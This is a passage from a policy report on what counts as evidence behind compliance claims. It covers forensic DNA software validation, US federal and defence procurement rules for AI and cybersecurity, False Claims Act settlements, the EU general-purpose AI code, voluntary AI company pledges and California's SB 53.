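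In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of true contributors. The report concluded that the software had performed as expected but did not specify what error rates would have been unacceptable. To test whether repeated runs gave similar answers, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York's 2021 study used eight samples with two to five contributors.

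New York's earlier report said that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". This can be true in a narrow sense, because some people's DNA resembles a mixture so closely by chance that even a perfect calculation gives a ratio above 1. But a laboratory still has to decide which samples carry too great a risk of this, and none of the five laboratories did. Some treated ratios near 1 as inconclusive, which screens out weak false positives but not extreme ones.

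ASB 018 is also unclear about who must do the testing. The Colorado report opens with a memo saying that ESR, a developer of the software, submitted the summary and data.

The finding that all five reports comply is weaker than it sounds. Only Maryland's claims compliance, and three are older than the standard. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. The researchers expect roughly 100 such reports to exist, so these five may be unrepresentative. Two of the researchers often testify as experts, and one of them, Nathaniel Adams, was a defence witness in Anderson's case. The study doesn't show that the software gave a wrong answer in any criminal case. But anyone can check the study's main point against the text of the standard, which lets a laboratory comply without setting a pass mark or a limit on use.

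Validated limits can determine whether a jury hears the evidence. Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, in which judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. If a laboratory never states a range, a defendant will find that argument much harder to make.

### How courts, developers and laboratories answer

The defence raised the lack of a pass mark in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a murder case in the Superior Court of New Jersey involving the DNA software STRmix. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge admitted the evidence. He replied to the defence that a laboratory's technical leader is responsible for deciding whether test results are sufficient. The laboratory therefore sets its own pass mark, much as NIST lets a company set its own tolerance for AI risk.

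The judge also called ASB 018 "binding" and treated it as another name for the ANSI National Accreditation Board. ASB 018 is a standard, which is binding only when a law, contract or accreditation programme requires it, and the board is a body that accredits laboratories. Still, the evidence of compliance was better than in Anderson's case. Witnesses testified that both laboratories were accredited to the standard and underwent regular audits against separate guidelines backed by the FBI. A defence expert also described STRmix's source code as reasonably well written. Audits make it more likely that a laboratory followed the standard, but the standard sets no pass mark and audits can't supply one.

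A reasonable defence of the wording is that laboratories use different equipment and handle different samples, so one threshold might suit few of them. Jin and colleagues accept this and would let each laboratory choose its own threshold, as long as it states one that its results could fail to meet.

Developers and laboratories had answered earlier critics with more data. A summary on STRmix's website describes a study of 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, done in response to a presidential advisory council. Kalafut (2022) presented a comparison of eight laboratories, with 115 mixtures and more than 61 million likelihood ratios, as a "direct response" to NIST. ESR (2021) objected that NIST's call for public data was a "novel requirement", but also published summary data from several studies. Pooled data are good evidence of how the software performs in general, but weaker evidence of whether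 one laboratory's analysts can use it on their hardest samples.

Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* presents Cybergenetics' side, arguing that testing TrueAllele on data is better than spending years reading its source code. It adds that the company gives trial lawyers hundreds of exhibits, which formed the core of the prosecution's material in Anderson's case. Developers can also disagree with the guidelines themselves. In *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*, Perlin (2025) complained that a draft from the FBI-backed group centred on problems specific to STRmix, his main competitor.

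Judges treat earlier admissions as a sign of general acceptance, so each ruling that admits the evidence makes the next one easier to win. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) lists more than fifty rulings for TrueAllele and nine successful appeals. Courts can still reopen the question. In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a hearing on the reliability of fingerprint evidence, a far older method than TrueAllele (Pease, Strauss and Goff, *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, 2026).

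### What carries over to AI

The study's most useful lesson for AI is that a requirement worded with "shall" can still be easy to meet. A standard under which a developer "shall address bias" would require little more than Measure 2.11 of the AI RMF, which the careless hiring firm met with one comparison and a memo. Jin and colleagues point to a similar problem in New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software, where earlier research suggests that an incomplete audit may still comply.

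A recruiter who chooses a ranking tool's settings affects its output, just as an analyst affects the software's output by estimating the number of contributors. Testing the tool alone can therefore miss errors that the recruiter and the tool produce together. Who ran the test also matters, because a buyer may treat a developer's results as its own.

Other parts of the study depend on features of forensic work. A DNA laboratory can mix samples from known people and check whether the software gets the answer right. There is no comparable set of correct answers for which job applicant is best, so an AI standard has to define what counts as an error before it can require an error rate. DNA software also does one narrow job, while a general-purpose model has too many uses for a laboratory to list every kind of input in advance.

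Criminal defendants can bring their own experts and challenge a claim of compliance before a judge, as Anderson did. A company buying an AI tool can question such a claim before it signs, but the job applicants the tool will rank usually have no say in the purchase.

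## What do public buyers accept as evidence?

Public buyers of AI often accept a supplier's written account of its own practices, though they can demand more. Current US federal rules favour testing, and the two main memos on the subject do not mention NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The strictest example comes from defence cybersecurity, where the Defense Department made a different NIST document binding on its contractors and later began to require outside checks.

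### How a framework claim earns points

Suppose a city wants software to rank job applicants. It publishes a tender that describes what it needs and how it will score bids. Suppliers fill in a questionnaire, a panel of officials scores their answers, and the city signs a contract with the winner. The city should then monitor whether the tool works as promised.

One question in this invented tender reads, "Describe how your AI governance aligns with the NIST AI RMF." A bidder can satisfy it with a description alone. The careful and careless hiring firms from earlier can both write a truthful one, because both evaluated bias and documented the results. The panel gives their two fluent answers the same marks. The careless firm spent less on testing, so it can also offer a lower price.

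| Criterion (maximum points) | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price (40) | 34 | 38 |
| Features (40) | 34 | 34 |
| AI governance, judged from written answers (20) | 18 | 18 |
| **Total** | **86** | **90** |
| AI governance, judged from the city's own bias test (20) | 17 | 6 |
| **Total with the test instead** | **85** | **78** |

The numbers are made up, but whenever the written answers earn equal marks, the governance points don't affect the result, and price or features decide it.

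If the supplier uses the same wording in a contract, promising to "maintain practices aligned with the NIST AI RMF", the city will struggle to prove a breach because NIST lets users choose which parts to follow. The contract manager can enforce a promise to report the tool's results by sex and age every quarter, and to withdraw any version in which the gap between groups exceeds a stated limit.

Suppliers often reuse their answers. SolarWinds, for example, sent customers to a page on its website. Some suppliers attach an auditor's SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These at least involve an outside check, though only of the organisation's controls or processes.

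Better questionnaires cover the product. The GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments that grew out of work in San José, California, publishes an AI FactSheet on which vendors describe a particular system's purpose, training and test data, measured performance, biases and the conditions in which it works poorly. To answer honestly, the careless firm would have to reveal the gap it found between men and women. The completed sheet is still a self-declaration, so it is more useful to a city when attached to the contract, because a false answer can then become a breach.

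Public buyers in the European Union can use voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a group supported by the European Commission drew up and revised in 2025. The version for high-risk systems follows the EU's AI Act. Once both sides sign, the supplier must run a risk-management system, keep technical documentation and allow human oversight, and the buyer can audit. The parties still have to agree on how accurate the system must be. A buyer that leaves this vague can audit but will have no accuracy threshold to check the results against.

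### What federal agencies must ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to use and buy AI. On 3 April 2025, it issued two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Both bind agencies but affect suppliers only through contracts.

Neither memo names the AI RMF. The Biden administration's 2024 memo on AI use encouraged agencies to borrow practices from it, but M-25-21 replaced that memo and dropped the reference. The required practices also have a different origin. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' memos to a decade of advocacy that led to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. A supplier's claim of "NIST alignment" therefore doesn't show that it meets the memos' requirements.

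Congress told OMB to find a way to make AI contracts "align with" its guidance. The phrase has some specific meaning here because OMB's memo on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), lists terms that contracts must include. The memo covers contracts from tenders issued on or after 30 September 2025, and renewals after that date. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products that contain some AI, such as ordinary word processors.

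Under the memo, agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. In independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. This data should closely resemble the data the system will process in use, and the supplier should not have access to it. A supplier that has seen the test data can train its system to pass the test without making it better at the real task.

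An agency may let the supplier do the testing, but it must watch closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The careless firm's bias memo, which contains one comparison on an old data set, would probably not meet that requirement. Nobody could reproduce the result without the data, and the data didn't resemble the agency's applicants.

The memo also tells agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor. OMB presents this mainly as a way to save money, but it may also improve the evidence. In Burnat and Davidson's model, buyers that can't easily switch have less reason to monitor vendors, who respond by doing less to prevent harm.

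The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to test such systems before deployment and write an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who had no part in developing the system must comment on the assessment, and a named person must then sign to accept the risk. Afterwards the agency must keep monitoring the system, and people it affects should be able to get a human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't follow them.

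The memo sets no maximum error rate, so an official could read that a tool's error rates differ widely between men and women and still accept it. The AI RMF has the same weakness. But under the memo, the official would have a documented result for that specific tool, with a reviewer's comments, and would have to sign the decision. The panel would not learn of the gap from a questionnaire answer about alignment.

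An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice, with written reasons, if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt too, although the agency should apply the practices where it can. The two memos conflict on testing. Under M-25-21, an agency that can't inspect a model can send its evaluation data to the vendor and receive the results, but under M-25-22, vendors shouldn't have access to such data. An agency can avoid the conflict by running the queries itself, which M-25-21 also allows.

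How an agency classifies a tool can matter more than any of this. Under M-25-21, AI used for federal hiring, including pre-employment screening, is presumed to be high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. An agency can overturn the presumption in writing. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, said AI that helps evaluate applicants is likely not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

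On that view, an agency could buy the careless firm's ranking tool without an impact assessment, provided a recruiter makes the final choice. This is reasonable if the recruiter reads every application. But a recruiter who receives 500 applications and reads the 20 that the tool ranks highest has let the tool reject the other 480.

### Contract terms for language models

Newer federal rules cover large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In December 2025 OMB issued memo M-26-04 on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy. OMB told agencies to obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on truthfulness and neutrality.

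The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, has gone further and written a standard clause. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and a final text that took effect on 19 October. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations so that it could apply before formal rulemaking. The clause covers contracts in which the government buys a language model, or a product that depends on one, and government data passes through it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final terms in detail and mentions no duty to follow the AI RMF. One definition in the clause draws on another NIST document, the SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, but only to define open-source software.

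GSA's AI contract clause combines evidence of very different strength. Contractors show compliance through supply-chain paperwork, by passing the terms on to subcontractors, collecting statements from them and documenting their own checks, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). They must also use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, and to have it acknowledge uncertainty. Even many wrong answers from a model might not prove that its maker failed to make a reasonable effort.

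But the government also reserves the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use at any time. Under the June draft, it could test without warning and keep its benchmarks secret beforehand, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secret tests are hard for suppliers to game but also hard to prepare for, and a badly designed one could penalise a good product.

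Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They have seven days to disclose a material change that substantially increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. Disclosure is useful because a model can change after the agency has tested it. But it works only if the contractor measures these things, since a company that has never tested its model for bias may not notice an increase.

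The final clause also overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, as Wiley notes, so a disclaimer on the contractor's website can't cancel these duties. However, GSA narrowed the clause in response to industry comments and, among subcontractors, it now covers only those that handle government data. A company that builds a product on another developer's model, and runs that model on its own servers, may therefore have little contractual power to get evidence from the developer.

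### How a NIST document became binding on defence contractors

NIST Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings of military equipment. NIST can't order a private company to follow it, but the Defense Department made it binding through a contract clause that required contractors handling such information to implement it by the end of 2017.

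The document was much better suited to this than the AI RMF would be, because the version the department uses contains 110 requirements that an assessor can check a company against. For example, it requires multi-factor authentication, which means that certain users need something besides a password to log in. The department also fixed the version by telling contractors to keep following the second revision when NIST published a third in 2024.

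At first, contractors largely attested to their own compliance. A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently implementing the required controls. From late 2020, the department made contractors score themselves and enter the result in a government database before they could win a contract that required SP 800-171.

The score starts at 110 and falls by one, three or five points for each missing requirement, depending on its importance. A contractor that lacks ten five-point requirements and five three-point ones scores 110 − 50 − 15 = 45. The lowest possible score is −203. Assessors might disagree on some items, but a contractor that scores 45 can't honestly report 104.

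Procurement rules are still changing, so suppliers should check any clause they cite against the current version. For example, DoD contracting officers have used revised text on information security since 1 February 2026 under *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*.

### False scores and the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, or uses a false statement to get one paid. "Knowingly" includes deliberately or recklessly ignoring the truth. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, usually 15% to 30%.

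Insiders matter a great deal because the engineers know whether the controls exist, while a contracting officer sees only the score in the database.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. According to the Justice Department, it reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The $4.6 million also covered other failings, including using an outside email host without ensuring that it met the required security standard.

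Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the business involved, agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million. The government alleged that Raytheon had worked on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts using an internal system that did not meet the security rules for that work and, among other failings, had no proper security plan. The case began with a lawsuit by a former Raytheon engineering director.

In September 2025 the Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 after the government alleged that a university laboratory had done sensitive defence research without antivirus software. The government also alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist. If that is right, the score was false because it did not describe anything the contracts covered. A claim to follow an AI framework has the same problem when it does not cover the product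 being bought.

All three cases settled, so they don't show how a court would have ruled on the government's theories. The government might have struggled to prove materiality at trial. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a broken requirement must matter to the government's decision to pay, and that labelling it a condition of payment doesn't by itself prove that it does. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material.

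The act also applies to AI contracts, but a vague claim about a framework would make a weak case. If the careless hiring firm told a federal agency that its tool was "aligned with the NIST AI RMF", the government would have as much trouble as the FTC proving the statement false. It would also have to show that alignment mattered to payment, which is difficult if the agency never asked for it. Both points would be much easier to prove if the contract required a quarterly bias test and the firm reported a gap of 2% when it had measured 15%.

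The mention of SP 800-171 in contracts was therefore only part of what made it enforceable. Contractors also had to meet specific requirements and report a score to the government, and they risked heavy damages if they knew the score was wrong. An agency that simply wrote "the contractor shall comply with the AI RMF" into its contracts would bind contractors to very little.

### From self-scoring to outside assessors

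The Defense Department decided that lawsuits after the event weren't enough. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme requires contractors to confirm their security before they win a contract. The department began adding this requirement to contracts on 10 November 2025.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | What it must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
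| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | All 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | The contractor or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | The 110 requirements plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years, after a Level 2 certification |

In the first year, companies mainly assessed themselves. In the second phase, which the department scheduled to begin on 10 November 2026, outside certification becomes the usual requirement for Level 2 contracts. A senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. Because this is a statement to the government, a false affirmation can lead to liability under the False Claims Act.

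A contractor can get conditional Level 2 status with 88 out of 110 points, provided it meets certain critical requirements and fixes the remaining gaps within 180 days. This pass mark makes it possible to fail, which the forensic standard ASB 018 does not, because it requires only "sufficient" testing.

Outside assessors solve only part of the problem. The contractor chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor some reason to be lenient. A Level 2 certificate covers the systems that handle sensitive information, not the weapons part or software that the contractor sells. Still, an assessor who asked to see the controls would probably have noticed that MORSECORP's score was 246 points too high.

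### Does stricter proof shut out small suppliers?

Strict requirements are harder on small companies because much of the cost is fixed. The Defense Department's CMMC estimates show this for a three-year cycle of assessment and annual affirmations at Level 2.

| Type of Level 2 assessment | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | About $37,000 | About $49,000 |
| Outside certification | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |

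A small company thus pays almost as much for certification as a large one. Spread over three years, $105,000 is $35,000 a year, which is 7% of defence revenue for a firm with $500,000 in annual defence sales but 0.35% for a firm with $10 million. The estimates also exclude the cost of implementing the security controls, on the grounds that contractors were already required to implement them. That is a fair way to count the cost of the new rule, but a company entering the defence market for the first time would have to pay for both the controls and the certification.

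AI suppliers have raised similar concerns about GSA's clause. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. In its August comments, PSC (2026) also called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable, because anyone can download these models and the developers may have no contract with the companies that use them. GSA's final clause partly addressed this complaint by limiting the duties to subcontractors that handle government data.

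Small suppliers have a good case against expensive certificates for low-risk products. A city that buys a chatbot to answer questions about library opening hours doesn't need a $105,000 assessment. OMB similarly tells federal agencies to keep risk management in proportion to the expected risk.

The case against tests that the buyer runs is weaker. A large company can pay a compliance team to write impressive answers about frameworks, so scoring bids on those answers also favours large companies. The careful firm in the invented tender, which loses on paperwork but wins on the test, could be the smaller of the two. For a test, the supplier mostly has to provide some staff time and access to the product.

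Much of the expense then moves to the buyer, and a small town may have nobody who can design a bias test. Sharing results would help. OMB tells federal agencies to reuse each other's assessments of AI performance, and under its procurement memo, contracts must not stop an agency from disclosing test results internally. If forty towns want the same hiring tool, one of them could test it on realistic applications and give the results to the rest. The supplier would then face one serious test instead of forty questionnaires, though each town would still need to check that its own applicants and settings were similar to those in the test.

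## What does signing a code of practice or pledge show?

Suppliers can also tell a buyer that they have signed a code of practice or a public pledge. A signature proves only that a company made a promise, and some pledges make it much easier than others to check whether the company kept it. The EU's code for general-purpose AI is backed by a regulator and fines, but signing it doesn't establish that a model complies with the law.

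### Who signed the EU's code

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that put new general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, on the EU market. Article 53 requires them to document their models and have a copyright policy, among other things. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks as well.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

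The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. If xAI told customers only that it had "signed the EU code", a publisher worried about copyright could wrongly assume that xAI had signed the copyright chapter.

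*European Commission Provides Guidelines for Complying With AI Act* (PYMNTS, 2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the code. The Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the list of signatories either. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and a company may comply by other means, so a missing signature isn't evidence that it broke the law.

### What a signatory commits to

A senior executive signs a form, and the company commits to following the chapters it has chosen. In return, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on monitoring whether the company follows the code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the act, for example by comparing them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

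The code creates no legal obligations, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers, so a signatory doesn't break the law merely by ignoring a measure. But it loses its most convenient evidence of compliance and has to show in some other way that it meets the act.

Signatories can withdraw at any time, and when the code changes, they have to decide whether to sign the new version. A buyer should therefore ask which version a supplier signed and whether that signature is still in effect.

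Until August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would treat a signatory that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith rather than as having broken its commitments. This was reasonable for measures that take months to build, such as better cybersecurity, but it also meant that a company could appear on the public list for a year with much of the work undone.

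That grace period has ended. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a signatory's newest model may be subject to enforcement while an older one that a customer still uses is not.

### Relying on a code and being presumed to comply

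EU law gives more weight to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, than to codes of practice. A provider that meets a suitable standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider that follows a code of practice can rely on it to demonstrate compliance but doesn't get that presumption. *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, on ai-act-law.eu, reproduces the passage of the act's preamble that describes both routes.

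Suppose the Commission suspects that three developers protect their models poorly against theft. The first has met a harmonised standard on cybersecurity, so the Commission must produce evidence strong enough to overturn the presumption that it complies. The second has carried out the code's security measures and can offer its records as evidence, but the Commission may decide that they aren't enough. The third signed the code but carried out none of its measures, so it can show only that it promised to.

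When the European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the act in 2026, they made clear in recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission had said the same in its 2025 guidelines, but added that it might take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Signing could therefore lower a company's fine, even though it doesn't prove compliance.

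The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also ended the Commission's power to approve a code by formal legal act. Instead, the Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It had already confirmed, together with a board of national representatives, that the general-purpose code is adequate. That assessment covered the text of the code, not any signatory's practices, though a salesperson might wrongly cite it as support for "our EU-approved safety practices".

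The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because harmonised standards have been slow to arrive, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't apply to general-purpose models. A firm that sells a hiring tool in Europe thus has another year before most of those duties apply, and until then a claim to be "AI Act compliant" may refer to very little.

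### The code on marking AI-generated content

Another EU code covers labels and hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government list of documents under the AI Act, gives the code's publication date as 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but Article 50 of the act makes marking compulsory. Generative systems launched since 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, and older ones had until 2 December.

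A company that signs the code has chosen how to meet a duty it already had. A buyer still needs to know whether the company's marks work, and the code leaves much of that assessment to the company. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports that the code names no particular technique because no single one yet has all the properties Article 50 requires. Providers test their marks with their own methods until common benchmarks exist.

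To test on a small scale what this could mean in practice, the researchers took watermarking tools from Google and Meta, generated five outputs for each of four media, and made ordinary changes such as paraphrasing a text or adding noise to a recording.

| Medium | Marks detected in originals | Marks detected after ordinary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 |
| Images and video | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

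The figures are weak evidence about any particular product because they come from few samples and from openly available models rather than the companies' own products. They still show why a buyer should ask for test results. Two signatories could both mark everything they generate, but one company's marks could disappear as soon as a user rewrote a paragraph.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

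The best evidence on whether AI companies keep such promises concerns the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained starting in July 2023. Sixteen companies eventually made eight commitments, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over 50%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI.

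Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. If two companies both hire outside experts to attack a model before release, and only one publishes anything about it, only that company earns the points. The eleven zeros therefore don't show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, since the description could help someone steal the weights.

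A company can disclose that someone has checked its security without revealing how the security works. If it makes a public promise and then discloses nothing, the public can't tell whether it kept the promise. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments more than the companies. The White House created no mechanism to monitor what signatories did or to inform the public. Much of the wording was also vague, so a rubric based on it could be stricter or more lenient than the White House intended.

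The large differences between companies' scores give buyers reason to be cautious. All sixteen could truthfully say they had made the White House commitments, whether they scored 83% or 13%.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

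The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
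| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Unlike the 2023 commitments, most of these promises are easy to check, because they concern plain facts such as whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. But there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so a company could set low standards and meet them on time. A company also only has to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

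The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define the auditor's qualifications, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that excludes the largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who can do them. But without these definitions, two companies could both meet the December deadline with audits of very different quality.

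Two other pledges followed. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. In December, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to ten principles after a summit with King Charles III, according to *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The principles call for AI that serves humans and protects the environment.

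A company that has kept its promises can make some true claims about each pledge, but those claims are narrower than what it might want to advertise.

| Pledge | What the company could truthfully say | What its signature doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose code | "We signed all three chapters and apply them to this model." | "The EU has found this model compliant." |
| White House Accord, in January 2027 | "We have hired an outside auditor to assess our safety controls." | "Our models have passed a White House safety audit." |
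| Paris Call | "We have promised outside testing where appropriate." | "Outside experts test all our models." |
| Dumfries House Principles | "We agree with these ten principles." | "Our AI meets the Dumfries House standard." |

The claims on the right would be risky in the United States for the same reasons as BetterHelp's seal and the claims in the Privacy Shield cases. A signatory that advertised a completed audit when it had only hired the auditor would be making the same kind of false claim.

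### When a company must follow its own framework

Many developers of advanced AI have also published their own safety frameworks. Such a framework typically describes which dangerous abilities the company will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

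A company that writes its own framework can normally change or ignore it. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, limits that freedom for large developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must write a framework for those models, publish it and comply with it. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

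Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and the developer then releases a model without that test. Without SB 53, a regulator would probably have to argue that the broken promise deceived customers and affected their decisions. Under SB 53, the attorney general can compare the framework with what the company did. The promise was voluntary in that the developer chose its content, but once published, it binds the developer until the developer changes it.

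SB 53's weak point is that it lets developers choose what to promise. Their frameworks must cover certain subjects, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and secures its model weights, but the law mostly requires developers to describe their approach and doesn't set a minimum. A developer that promised only to "conduct testing where appropriate" would be very hard to catch breaking that promise. As in the SolarWinds case, a company that writes precisely takes on more legal risk than one that writes vaguely. The $1 million penalty is also modest, at less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers.

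The EU code's safety and security chapter similarly commits signatories to write a safety framework and follow it, and the Commission monitors whether they do. A European regulator can impose a much larger fine if a failure to follow the framework also breaks the act.

### Paying an outsider to check

Regulators and customers cannot easily see what happens inside an AI company. Homewood and colleagues propose that companies hire an independent party to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. At the time of their paper, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews.

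They distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether the company did what its framework promises, from an adequacy review, which checks whether those promises, properly carried out, would keep the risk acceptable. A company whose framework allows it to release almost anything could easily pass a compliance review, just as the DNA laboratories could satisfy a standard that set no pass mark.

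A reviewer could work directly from the framework's text, or first turn it into a list of specific controls. If the framework commits signatories to "protect model weights", the reviewer might check that only named staff can copy them and that someone examines the access records every month. The list makes the review more consistent, though the reviewer has to decide what a vague commitment requires.

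The proposal offers three versions, from cheap to thorough.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and a firm that tests AI | An accounting firm and specialists |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and how staff use procedures |
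| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to any release or other action | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Frequency | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

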